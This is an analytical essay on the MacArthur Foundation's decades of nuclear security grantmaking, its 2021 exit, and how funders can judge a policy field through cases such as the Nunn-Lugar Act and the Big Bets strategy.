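# The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security funding, and what it says about judging a field built by funders

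## How grants build a policy field, and how such a field is judged

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a philanthropy based in Chicago, began funding work on nuclear dangers in the 1980s, and from 2016 it gave more to that work than any other foundation. In February 2021, as it recounts in *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field*, it announced a change of course and planned to leave the field after a last round of grants. Its staff wrote in *Hard choices and inspiring creativity* that they "did not see a line of sight" to the goals of their latest strategy in the time they had set. Their evaluators used "line of sight" to mean evidence that progress so far makes the later goals clearly likely.

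MacArthur's decision raised the question of how to judge a field that a few donors built. If the problem its experts work on gets worse, the field may have failed, or it may have done useful work in a decade when other events outweighed it. AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, also grew on philanthropic money, and its funders face the same difficulty.

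### Who pays for nuclear policy work

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company, invests it, and gives some away each year. The James Irvine Foundation in California held $1.4 billion and made grants of $78 million in 2008, according to the Bridgespan Group's *The Strong Field Framework* (2009), a guide that Irvine commissioned. A foundation has no voters or customers to satisfy, so it can pay for work whose results may take decades to appear. Its board can also end that funding whenever it chooses.

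Few funders other than foundations pay for independent work on nuclear policy. Companies cannot sell a lower risk of nuclear war, because people benefit from it whether or not they contributed to it. Governments employ many nuclear experts, but those experts serve current policy, and a defense ministry has little reason to pay outsiders to question its plans or publish what it would rather keep private. In 2021, for example, the British government said it would no longer disclose how many nuclear weapons it holds (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI).

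MacArthur's nuclear grants were small compared with what governments spend on nuclear weapons. The grants came to $100.8 million from October 2014 to June 2020. The nine nuclear-armed states spent about $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, according to an estimate by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) reported in Jordan News' *With a 19% Increase... Global Nuclear Weapons Spending Reached Around $119 Billion*. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of MacArthur's total in less than eight hours. Submarines cost more than salaries, so this comparison can't show how much money policy work should get, but it helps explain how one foundation could matter so much. Alexandra Toma, a specialist in peace and security philanthropy, still called the area "highly neglected" in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022).

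Much of the foundation money pays for research, such as proposals for disposing of surplus plutonium, and for the time researchers spend briefing officials and congressional staff. Some pays for unofficial talks between countries, either among experts without government posts ("track 2") or among such experts and officials attending in a private capacity ("track 1.5"). These talks can keep countries in contact when their governments have stopped speaking to each other. Foundations also pay for training. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges capstone's final grantees* lists the Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship, which places young people with policy organizations in Washington.

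American law limits private foundations' involvement in lobbying. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), a report by evaluators MacArthur hired from the firm ORS Impact, describes how the foundation complied. MacArthur could support a project that included lobbying only if its grant was smaller than the project's non-lobbying costs and it earmarked nothing for lobbying. If a project cost $500,000 and $100,000 of that went to lobbying, MacArthur could give less than $400,000. Alternatively, it could forbid the grantee to lobby with its money. These rules probably help explain why foundations favor studies and meetings over campaigns for particular bills.

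Together these people and organizations form a field, which Bridgespan Group defines as a community working towards a common goal with a set of common approaches. In *What is field building anyway*, Ploughshares, a foundation that funds only nuclear work, counts thought leaders, activists, academics, funders and affected communities as members of the nuclear field. Field building means making grants to create or strengthen such a community rather than to achieve one policy result. A funder might pay for fellowships, an annual meeting or an organization's rent, hoping that a stronger community will achieve results that nobody can yet specify. Five large funders, including MacArthur, tried a version of this when they launched N Square to inspire new ways of working on nuclear problems, as N Square's *After Eight* recounts.

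### The material and the treaty

Every nuclear explosive needs a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, most commonly highly enriched uranium or plutonium (Friess, Kütt and colleagues, *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*). MacArthur and its evaluators called the two "weapons-usable material." The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world held about 1,240 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 570 metric tons of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity." Carnegie Endowment (2005) repeats these figures but warns that the exact amount a weapon needs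 is secret. By the IAEA's figures, the world's stocks equal about 120,000 significant quantities. Dismantling a warhead leaves its material intact, so countries can shrink their arsenals and keep the means to rebuild them.

The nuclear regime is the set of treaties, norms and national policies that govern these weapons and materials. At its center is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to pass weapons on. The other members promise not to acquire any and accept IAEA safeguards, which check that civilian material stays civilian. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member undertakes to negotiate in good faith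 towards disarmament. Article II's ban on acquiring weapons is more precise than Article VI's duty to negotiate, which has no deadline. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea hold weapons outside the treaty's terms. In May 2026, members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document at their review conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

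### What a funder can measure

A theory of change is a funder's written chain of steps from its grants to the result it wants. Evaluators use the phrase in several senses, and Brown (2020), in *Unpacking the Theory of Change*, calls it "as popular as it is confusing." In MacArthur's version, grants would pay for policy proposals, dialogue and training, so that officials would know more and keep talking to their counterparts abroad. This would lead to a steadier nuclear regime by 2025, and by 2030 governments would negotiate an agreement to end production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stocks. Grantees control much of the first step but very little of the last. Longer chains are also less likely to succeed. If a chain has five steps, and each is 70 percent likely once the one before it has happened, the whole chain succeeds about one time in six.

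A funder can take measurements at three points along such a chain. Activity, which covers grants, staff, papers and meetings, is the easiest to measure. MacArthur made 228 grants to 88 organizations under its last big nuclear strategy. A reader can learn a good deal about the foundation's effort from those figures, but almost nothing about nuclear danger.

Influence means that the work changed a decision. For example, Gienapp and colleagues link grantees to the US decision to fund research on whether naval submarines could run on low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. Their evidence came from interviews, surveys and documents. But officials hear from many people before they decide, and the evaluators admit that it is "challenging to objectively isolate the contribution story" of one set of grants.

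The risk itself is harder still, because nobody can observe the probability of nuclear war. Analysts watch indicators instead, and these can move in opposite directions. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, and the total is still falling because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. Yet the number in military stockpiles for potential use rose by about 130 over the year, to 9,745. Whether a funder reported progress would therefore depend on which count it tracked.

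Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A field can be active without influencing anything, and it can have influence even as a war or an election raises the risk. In that case, its work may still have kept the risk from rising further. To credit or blame the field for a change in risk, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it.

### The Strong Field Framework

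Some funders therefore examine a field's capacity, or what it is equipped to do. Bridgespan, a nonprofit consultancy, developed a checklist for this called the Strong Field Framework while assessing a California effort to combine college preparation with career education in high schools. Its team interviewed more than 60 people, including a few prominent skeptics, and listed the field's strengths and weaknesses under five elements. The framework produces a profile but no overall score.

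Shared identity comes first because it connects the others. Assessors ask whether people see themselves as members of one field, agree on its purpose and collaborate. One nuclear example is Ploughshares' Aligning Action, an online platform where more than 150 users from nearly 100 organizations learn about each other's work. Registering is weak evidence of a common purpose, though, because people who want to abolish nuclear weapons can sign up alongside people who want to manage them more safely.

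Standards of practice are codified methods, model projects and professional training. Nuclear policy has no equivalent of a medical license, but parts of it have strict conventions. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) sorts material by whether it is available for weapons and whether international inspectors monitor it. Britain declares 501 kilograms of its highly enriched uranium as civilian, but the panel lists it as unsafeguarded because international inspectors don't monitor it. Such conventions let readers find out why two estimates differ.

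Assessors judge a field's knowledge base by looking for researchers, ways to share their findings, and credible evidence that the field's practices work. Independent warhead counts are a good nuclear example. In earlier years, official data on deployments came from New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, which expired without a replacement in February 2026. Kristensen and Korda base their estimates mainly on observed forces and on how much fissile material states are believed to have produced. Their figures hold up fairly well. In March 2026 an American commander put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, compared with their estimate of perhaps 4,400.

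Leadership and grassroots support covers influential people, exemplary organizations and a broad base of backing. ICAN is the obvious nuclear example. It won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for championing a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, although no nuclear-armed state has joined it, as L'Orient Today reports in *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. According to a footnote in the original framework, some fields, such as conflict resolution, succeeded without broad public support. It is debatable whether nuclear policy is one of them, because much of its work is advising a small number of officials.

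The fifth element is funding together with supportive policy, which means enough money from several kinds of source and laws that help the field's work. The Cooperative Threat Reduction program, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, is one such policy. In the MacArthur Foundation's *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, Kennette Benedict, who once ran the foundation's peace and security grantmaking, calls the program one of the biggest policy successes to which the grants contributed.

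A field can do well on all five elements and still be wrong. Ploughshares describes those who want a larger role for nuclear weapons as "enormously well-funded, well-organized, and well-connected," which is close to Bridgespan's description of a strong field. Scoring a field against the checklist cannot establish which side is right about what keeps people safe, or that the risk has fallen.

The demand for evidence that practices work partly answers this objection in education, where researchers had compared students in career academies with a control group over 15 years. Nobody can run a similar trial of track 2 talks by holding them in a random half of the world's crises. When MacArthur's evaluators later applied the framework to nuclear policy, they credited the field with a "vast knowledge base," despite weaknesses elsewhere. The strength they cited in *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation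 and Learning Synthesis* (2024) was the field's output of publications and events, which is a measure of activity. Bridgespan became more cautious about field building in general, and in *Field building for population level change* (2020) it wrote that few such efforts were achieving impact at scale.

### Mature, stalled and waiting fields

Three working labels, mature, stalled and waiting, help connect a field's capacity with its results. They depend on whether the field can use an opening, a period when decision-makers are actively considering a change, and whether one has come. A mature field can use openings and can renew itself without relying on any one funder, by training successors, finding new money and dropping failed ideas. A stalled field cannot use an opening, perhaps because its proposals are out of date or officials no longer trust its experts. A waiting field has usable proposals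 and people whom officials will listen to, but no opening has come.

In a decade of unfavorable politics, a funder may be unable to tell whether a policy field has stalled or is waiting for a political opening. In both cases, reports come out and meetings take place, but policy doesn't change. More money for a stalled field may only buy more reports. But if a funder abandons a field that is waiting, the people who could have advised a government may have moved to other jobs by the time it wants their advice. Because people can say that any field without results is waiting, the claim needs evidence, such as what the field did with earlier openings or whether other donors step in when its largest funder leaves.

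## 1984 to 2014: MacArthur helps build the nuclear policy field

Nuclear policy experts had their biggest opportunity in the autumn of 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and had about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. American researchers had a plan ready, partly because foundations had been funding arms control work for almost twenty years.

The Ford Foundation was funding university centers in this field before MacArthur. In *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*, Evangelista (2025) traces the main centers to Ford, whose board set aside $4.5 million for them in 1973. Harvard got $3 million and Cornell $400,000. Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty feared that the arms control experts of the Second World War generation would retire without successors.

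### The program of 1984

Jerome Wiesner, a MacArthur board member who had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on science, led the creation of the foundation's peace and security program in 1984, when the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons. In an interview with the MacArthur Foundation, Kennette Benedict recalled that the Vietnam War had put many young people off the subject, so few newcomers were questioning established ideas about deterrence. Wiesner wanted graduate students and postdoctoral fellows to ask their seniors "rude questions."

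Wiesner recruited Ruth Adams to run the program. Adams had long edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and came from the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists had met since 1957. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, the board and its advisers spent the first year debating whether to fund work on nuclear weapons alone or on the wider causes of war, and chose a broad approach. Over seven years, Adams helped give $133 million to 655 recipients, an average of about $200,000 each. The most famous recipient was Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers.

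Much of MacArthur's early money went to people. It funded fellowships at major universities, scholars elsewhere through the Social Science Research Council, and research and writing by journalists, activists and independent analysts. Bonnie Jenkins, who did research at Harvard with MacArthur's support, later became the State Department's under secretary for arms control. We can't infer from a few such careers how many fellows stayed in the field.

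The foundation also supported institutions. Stanford's center for international security was tiny when the grants began, Benedict said, and MacArthur gave Harvard's Belfer Center some of its first funding in 1984. But Ford had been supporting the Harvard center, under an earlier name, for eleven years by then, so at Harvard, at least, MacArthur was enlarging an existing center.

MacArthur also funded contact with the Soviet Union. With Carnegie Corporation of New York and the W. Alton Jones Foundation, it supported a group of American and Soviet scientists who developed arms control options for Mikhail Gorbachev. In the late 1980s it paid for American scientists and environmentalists to board a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles and take measurements alongside Soviet colleagues. John Holdren, then on MacArthur's board, doubted that anyone else would have funded the trip, although Carnegie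 and W. Alton Jones were also paying for verification experiments.

After the Cold War most large foundations lost interest in security research. MacArthur kept funding it but widened its program to include migration, refugees and sustainability. In 2002 it offered universities money for faculty posts in which scientists would work on security policy, if the universities agreed to pay for the posts afterwards. Cornell created a new post, but Evangelista writes that many other universities used the grants for posts they already had. A count of the posts MacArthur funded would therefore overstate how many it added.

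### From grants to the Nunn-Lugar law

The success foundations cite most often is the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which began the Cooperative Threat Reduction program. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) reconstructs its origins from memoirs, foundation reports and academic studies.

The research came first. Between December 1984 and December 1989, MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, the last worth $5 million over five years. Carnegie supported the same work. John Steinbruner at Brookings, Ashton Carter at Harvard and William Perry at Stanford developed the idea of "cooperative security," in which rival countries would protect themselves by securing and reducing their arsenals together. In 1991 Carter's team wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how control over the Soviet arsenal could fail as the country broke up. It recommended an American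 assistance program.

Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia had meanwhile reached a similar view on a visit to Moscow after the failed coup of August 1991. He believed Washington had to help the Soviet leadership keep control of its weapons. With Representative Les Aspin, he proposed using defense money for humanitarian aid and to secure and dismantle weapons. Many members of Congress saw this as foreign aid, the White House gave little support, and the two men withdrew the proposal in mid-November.

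Six days later, on November 19, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar of Indiana. Carter presented the Harvard study, then stayed with the senators' aides to draft a bill. On November 21 he gave the same briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. The Senate passed the measure 86 to 8 on November 25, and President Bush signed it on December 12. The senators had voted for $500 million, but the final act authorized $400 million, according to the MacArthur Foundation. The foundation also says that studies it supported helped win the votes.

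### How much of the credit belongs to the grants

The withdrawn proposal allows a rough comparison, because the politics of Soviet aid shifted within two weeks and the briefings took place during that time. Nunn and Lugar said that Carter's analysis had persuaded colleagues. But Lugar's sponsorship also made the second attempt bipartisan, and the new bill concentrated on weapons. Four Soviet officials and analysts had also just been in Washington asking for help. One of them, the deputy atomic energy minister Viktor Mikhailov, told senators that his country lacked the facilities and money to store and dismantle its warheads. The senators' aides were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived.

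Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed such a law without the foundation-funded study, but almost certainly not as fast. That seems a fair reading, and speed mattered a good deal because the Soviet Union ceased to exist that December.

Carnegie's part is easier to document than MacArthur's. Carnegie funded the Harvard study, Hamburg arranged the decisive meeting, and the foundation paid for the senators' trip to Russia and Ukraine in March 1992. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) gives the credit to a task force that Carnegie funded, and leaves MacArthur out. Soskis names both foundations as funders of the task force, but could not find MacArthur's internal reports, so MacArthur's share may look smaller than it was. MacArthur's strongest claim to credit is its years of support for Brookings. Soskis also quotes a casebook on philanthropy that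 says it would be "a gross oversimplification" to credit the act directly to either foundation's grants.

Benedict recalled that MacArthur-supported experts started discussing cooperative security with Nunn and Lugar at a gathering "around 1992," but the act was already law by then. If she has the year right, that conversation can't have led to the bill. An earlier conversation is plausible, because both foundations paid for seminars that brought legislators and scholars together.

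The figures for the program's achievements also need care. Lugar counted 7,514 warheads deactivated or destroyed by December 2009. Benedict credited the program with more than 28,000 in Russia and 13,000 in the United States, which probably includes weapons the two governments would have retired anyway. The program also removed 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994, which Carnegie estimated was enough for 20 to 30 weapons.

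Benedict (2004) called the program, on which the government had by then spent nearly $8 billion, "not a bad return for about $2 million in philanthropic investment." But the $8 billion is a cost to taxpayers, and the benefit is whatever danger the program removed. The $2 million is also too low for the whole effort, since MacArthur's last grant to Brookings alone was $5 million. It may cover the work most directly tied to the bill, but Carter and Perry also depended on research centers that donors had supported for years. An accounting that stops at the Senate vote also leaves out their later careers, in which Perry became secretary of defense and Carter ran the program as an assistant secretary.

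The evidence supports the view that foundations helped Congress act sooner and with a better plan, and that MacArthur was one of several that funded the thinking behind it. Judged by whether it could take advantage of a political opening, the field was in good shape in 1991, because its experts had usable proposals and senators would listen to them.

### Krepon's longer list

Michael Krepon co-founded the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that MacArthur and Carnegie supported. He credited grant-funded experts and activists with far more than one law. His list in Arms Control Wonk's *The Gift of Giving* (2012) includes the Pugwash meetings, the campaigns against atmospheric nuclear tests, the arms control theory that academics worked out in the early 1960s, the treaties against testing and acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and the programs to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold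 War. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, written in response to MacArthur's exit, he added that they had pressed for deep cuts in nuclear forces before Ronald Reagan took up the goal.

Several of these achievements predate MacArthur's program by twenty years, so they are evidence for philanthropy in general. Krepon, who warned readers in 2012 about his conflicts of interest, acknowledged "many reasons" for the results besides grants. Benedict's 2004 list is narrower and easier to check. It includes the American moratorium on nuclear testing and the 1995 decision to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, and she named groups that had campaigned for each.

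Krepon also wanted funders to count what had not happened, above all the use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That was reasonable, since prevention is the purpose of the work. But a year without nuclear war is weak evidence about what prevented one. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was 1 percent a year. The world would then have had a 69 percent chance of avoiding one from 1984 to 2021. If grantees had halved the risk, that chance would have been 83 percent. Avoiding nuclear war was likely in both cases, so a funder who looked only at that outcome could hardly tell whether its grantees had achieved an enormous success or had no effect.

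### What thirty years of grants cost

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, published when the foundation announced its last big nuclear program, reports more than 1,700 grants worth more than $443 million over three decades. A later *Nuclear Challenges* page puts the earlier giving at $460 million. The two figures are compatible because the first is a minimum, and the second may include grants from the old program's last months.

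Neither figure covers only nuclear work. The launch figure also includes science and technology policy and Asian security, and NonProfit PRO's *MacArthur Foundation Commits $68 Million to Support Regional Cooperation* describes one large Asian security initiative. The foundation puts all its nuclear grantmaking since 1984 at roughly $550 million, but $460 million plus the $100 million and $30 million of its last two programs comes to $590 million. The foundation may have started from $443 million and left out the final $30 million, which would give $543 million, close to the published total.

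Roughly $450 million over thirty years is $15 million a year. Under Adams the average had been $19 million, before any adjustment for inflation.

### Funders that left earlier

Few foundations funded nuclear policy for as long as MacArthur did. Ford turned to social justice and education at home, but it had given Harvard's center an endowment, which the Belfer family renewed in 1997, and the center continued after Ford lost interest in it. The Winston Foundation, which had supported disarmament groups since 1986, chose to give away all its assets, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Winston Foundation to Close After 14 Years* reported. The John Merck Fund's *Disarmament Grantmaking* records 482 grants worth $16.5 million before the fund stopped in 2001. The fund's board admired the grantees' work but thought a foundation of its size could achieve more by working on the environment than by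 trying to influence governments' nuclear decisions.

W. Alton Jones's exit left the largest funding gap. Benedict estimated that it had been giving $10 million to $12 million a year, out of about $40 million for the whole peace and security field. In September 2001 it announced that it would dissolve and divide its $400 million endowment among three new foundations run by the founder's descendants. Employees heard the press release on the day it went out, according to The Hook's *Lost foundation*, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* lost its third-largest funder. Former employees suspected that relatives wanted to fund different things, but the family gave no public explanation, so observers could not tell from the exit whether the grants were working.

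Other sources replaced only part of the lost grant money. Share prices had fallen, so the remaining foundations could not make up the difference. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, founded by Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner, started in 2001 with about $50 million a year, more than the whole field had been receiving. But much of that went to direct operations, such as moving highly enriched uranium out of the former Yugoslavia, and American policy groups got less than they had expected. The Kirsch Foundation's *The Nuclear Weapons Crisis* recounts that some groups at first just competed harder for what was left. Then funders and grantees began planning together, and Kirsch and Ploughshares paid for a lobbyist to work on an agenda shared by ten organizations.

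The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation entered the field when prospects looked better. In 2007 four senior American statesmen, including Nunn, had called for a world without nuclear weapons, and Barack Obama soon made nuclear security a priority. From 2008 to 2014 Hewlett made 128 grants worth $24.7 million, or about $3.5 million a year, and more than half of the money went to five organizations. Coefficient Giving's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* estimates that major American foundations spend about $30 million a year on the field.

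Hewlett then hired ORS Impact, the evaluator MacArthur would later use. *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) draws on 35 interviews and 720 reports by grantees and program officers. One interviewee called the field "moribund" before Hewlett arrived. The evaluators found that the field had leaned towards research, and that Hewlett's money for advocacy, communications and coordination helped build the campaign for the New START treaty of 2010. They also credited Hewlett with a code of conduct for exporters of nuclear power plants and with new expertise in Turkey and Brazil.

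These findings rely heavily on people with a stake in the answer. Of the 35 interviewees, 26 were grantees, other funders, or Hewlett's own staff and advisers. Many interviewees did not know that Hewlett's grants had allowed Ploughshares to coordinate the New START campaign, so their praise for the campaign was not simply gratitude to Hewlett. Their lack of knowledge also made Hewlett's contribution hard to isolate. ORS Impact deliberately chose not to judge success or failure.

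The evaluators were more critical of how Hewlett had measured progress. Hewlett had set more than 100 policy targets in seven years, and kept pursuing Senate approval of the treaty banning nuclear tests even after some interviewees thought the chance had gone. Program officers judged that over 80 percent of grants had met their targets, but grantees who wanted more money had reason to report success. Work with China and within NATO seemed stalled to grantees at first, but when interviewers asked further questions, the grantees described gains that nobody had set as targets, such as a more common language between American and Chinese experts.

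Other funders told the evaluators that Hewlett's departure was abrupt and opaque. Hewlett had consulted none of them before deciding to leave, even though they had shared plans with its staff for years. In 2014 Hewlett made some final grants to strengthen organizations, but the evaluators could not say who would pay for the work in Turkey and Brazil, or who would keep the groups coordinated.

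## 2015 to 2019: A time-limited bet on ending weapons material

A year after Hewlett made its last nuclear grants, MacArthur had to decide what to do with its own. Julia Stasch, a longtime staff member, became president in March 2015 and inherited 18 programs, along with special projects and research networks, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. Within six months she announced that many of them would end. "We need to make bigger bets on fewer things," she said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Inside MacArthur's Rapid Strategic Shift to 'Big Bets'* (2016).

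### Eighteen programs become four bets

In *Time for Change*, Stasch (2015) wrote that MacArthur would work mainly through large programs with a time limit or a specific objective. Some old programs could end because they had gone well. In juvenile justice, for instance, research on how adolescents differ from adults had influenced four Supreme Court decisions. The housing program would end even though affordable homes were still badly needed. Stasch promised that MacArthur would leave each field stronger than it had found it.

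She listed parts of the peace and security program among the work to be cut, but said the foundation was exploring a bet on nuclear weapons. The board endorsed that bet, called Nuclear Challenges, in December 2015. It followed bets on American jails and climate change, and a program against corruption in Nigeria became the fourth. The nuclear bet was the smallest of the four, and by Inside Philanthropy's count, the climate program eventually gave away about three and a half times as much.

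The MacArthur Foundation's *Design/Build* (2017), a guide for its staff, defines a Big Bet as applying significant resources to one problem to seek large-scale results "within a specified timeframe." MacArthur also had "enduring commitments" with no planned end, such as its fellowships for creative individuals and its grants in Chicago. After thirty years of nuclear grants, the foundation could have put the work in that category, but it chose to make it a Big Bet, which gave the program more prominence and a time limit.

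Stasch had worked in real estate, and she borrowed the term "design/build" from construction, where architects and builders work together from the start instead of one after the other. Staff would begin making grants while still developing the strategy, plan 18 months ahead, and revise as they learned. The foundation could end the work at scheduled reviews. The MacArthur Foundation's *Our Approach to Evaluation* describes these reviews as the formal occasion for the board to compare a Big Bet with its intended results.

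The staff guide gives four examples of reasons to end a strategy: its time is up, it has succeeded early, it has failed to produce results, or outside events will prevent it from succeeding. A foundation applying the last two would leave a field that is waiting for better conditions as readily as one that has stalled.

### Kramer's objection

Larry Kramer, the president of the Hewlett Foundation, thought big bets were a fad. In *Against Big Bets*, a 2017 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he described philanthropy as "infatuated with the idea of novelty" and complained that every writer on big bets defined the term differently. Some thought a big bet had to address a specific problem, yet published examples included university endowments and the upkeep of a single park.

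Kramer also objected to the hurry. In the Hewlett Foundation's *Adapting our philanthropy in trying times*, a letter about the events of 2017, he wrote that quick fixes do not bring meaningful change on complex social problems. He wanted foundations to commit for the long term to a whole community of grantees and fellow funders, and to adjust their goals as conditions changed. The Ford Foundation had made a similar choice in 2015. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *MacArthur and Ford Foundations Diverge on Strategy* reported that Ford increased general operating support, which grantees can spend as they choose, to build durable institutions.

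Supporters of big bets worried that donors were spreading their money too thinly or giving it to the wrong things. *Making Big Bets for Social Change* (Foster, Perreault and colleagues, 2016) pointed to a large gap between what donors said they wanted to achieve and where their biggest gifts went. William Foster, a partner at Bridgespan, debated Kramer at Stanford in May 2017. Stanford PACS's announcement of the debate, *When are Big Bets the Right Bet?* (2017), used Bridgespan's definition of a big bet, a targeted commitment of at least $10 million to an organization or defined initiative.

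MacArthur's own argument was more about the bet's time limit than its size. John Palfrey, who succeeded Stasch in 2019, argued that planning endings lets a foundation respond to a changing world. In *Changing With the World Around Us*, he added that a known end date lets staff prepare for their grantees' future. Amir Pasic, a dean at Indiana University's school of philanthropy, told Inside Philanthropy that big bets suit urgent problems where concentrated money could achieve a lot and waiting would be hard to defend.

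The history of nuclear policy mostly supports Kramer. The experts who helped Congress write the Nunn-Lugar Act in 1991 came from centers that Ford had begun funding in 1973, when nobody could have planned for the collapse of the Soviet Union. Bridgespan's later research also came closer to his view, finding that ten major American policy advances of the past century came from sustained effort, with setbacks. But Bridgespan studied only successes, and patience might have looked less effective in a study of sustained campaigns that failed.

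Kramer's approach also has a practical drawback, because a funder without a deadline can keep supporting a stalled field for decades, always expecting the next few years to be better. Hewlett itself had given up on nuclear policy after seven years. Stasch's model at least required the funder to ask, on a known date, whether to continue. Whether that was a fair test depended on the results MacArthur expected by then.

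### Why MacArthur chose the material

Governments had greatly reduced the number of nuclear weapons since the 1980s, to nearly 16,000 in 2015, but they had not cut their stocks of weapons-usable material to match. The MacArthur Foundation put those stocks at nearly 2,000 tons when it announced the bet. Stasch described the problem as how to end the world's reliance on this material "while still meeting growing demand for carbon-free energy." Nuclear power does not require highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, so MacArthur could oppose both without opposing reactors.

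Efforts to secure weapons material also had some momentum. Between 2010 and 2016, President Obama and other leaders held four Nuclear Security Summits, and many countries reduced or gave up their material. MacArthur and Carnegie jointly pledged up to $25 million for 2016 and 2017 to help secure what remained, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Scary Stakes*.

The theory of change had two parallel tracks. Grantees would work on the material itself, country by country, and would strengthen the nuclear regime so that governments would one day be willing to negotiate a worldwide agreement. Both tracks used the same three approaches: developing policy ideas, building relationships between countries, and strengthening the capacity of experts and their organizations.

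The foundation directed this work at five groups of countries and issues, called modules. For each part of a module, it named the kind of gain that seemed possible. A palliative gain slows a decline, a stabilizing gain keeps the situation from getting worse, and a transformative gain improves it. The table is based on the account by the foundation's evaluators.

| Module | Work | Gain sought |
|---|---|---|
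| United States | Congress; policy on weapons-usable material | Transformative |
| United States | Relations with Russia; weapons policy | Stabilizing or palliative |
| "Tough cases" | Iran | Preventive or stabilizing |
| "Tough cases" | North Korea | Stabilizing or palliative |
| Countries with and without nuclear weapons | Tensions between the two groups | Stabilizing |
| Threshold countries, meaning US allies that could reconsider their decision not to build weapons | Continued commitment to nonproliferation | Stabilizing |
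| Threshold countries | Material in Japan, South Korea and Germany | Transformative |
| Global fuel cycle | Production and stocks worldwide | Transformative |

The foundation hoped for improvement mainly in its work on weapons material. In relations with Russia, it aimed only to slow or stop the deterioration, although the United States and Russia owned about 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons.

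### From a briefing to a world without stockpiles

In the short term, MacArthur expected credible proposals, better-informed officials, open lines of communication and more capable experts. Grantees could write the proposals and arrange the meetings themselves, but they needed officials with the time to listen and enough authority to act. From 2017, for example, MacArthur paid for 18 fellows to work in Congress through a program at George Washington University. Seventeen of them worked in members' own offices, where only the member could decide whether to introduce a bill.

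The next result MacArthur sought was a stabilized regime by 2025. It had four measures for this: no new country with nuclear weapons, no significant increase in the number of weapons, little or no erosion of treaties and norms, and signs that policymakers considered the regime stable. This required leaders in Washington and Moscow to keep their agreements and leaders in Tehran and Pyongyang to show restraint. Grantees controlled none of these decisions. They often met senior officials, but rarely the ministers and heads of state who made the final choices.

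MacArthur had also decided against using public opinion to influence those leaders. Its staff assumed that public campaigns would be difficult and expensive, with little certainty of changing policy, so grantees relied on what the foundation's evaluators called an "inside game" of informing officials. That can work well when an official wants advice, but it gives a president who dislikes treaties little reason to keep one.

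According to a footnote in the evaluators' report, the 2025 target date assumed that if voters elected a president in 2020 who supported the regime, stabilizing it would take that president's entire term. The target therefore depended on an election outside any foundation's control, and most of the recovery would have to come after January 2021.

After the regime had stabilized, governments would negotiate an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The obvious candidate was a fissile material cutoff treaty, which would ban further production of the material. Diplomats had long discussed such a treaty at the UN's Conference on Disarmament, and grantees had helped draft a text before the Big Bet began. But some countries without nuclear weapons saw the treaty as a step towards disarmament, which made some countries with them wary, and only governments could settle that dispute.

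It is not entirely clear what MacArthur expected by 2030. The evaluators' report refers in different places to a negotiated agreement, to negotiation towards one, and to "a clear opening" for one. MacArthur's later summary uses the most demanding version, a negotiated agreement. These are different goals, since countries can negotiate for decades without signing anything. The agreement was also not a main focus of the grants. MacArthur was relying on a more stable regime and progress in individual countries to make it possible.

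The strategy set no date for its last step, which was to end production of weapons material and eliminate the stocks. A ban on production would leave existing material in place. The goal sounded narrower than disarmament but included it, because every nuclear weapon contains some of the material and governments would have to dismantle them all to eliminate the stocks.

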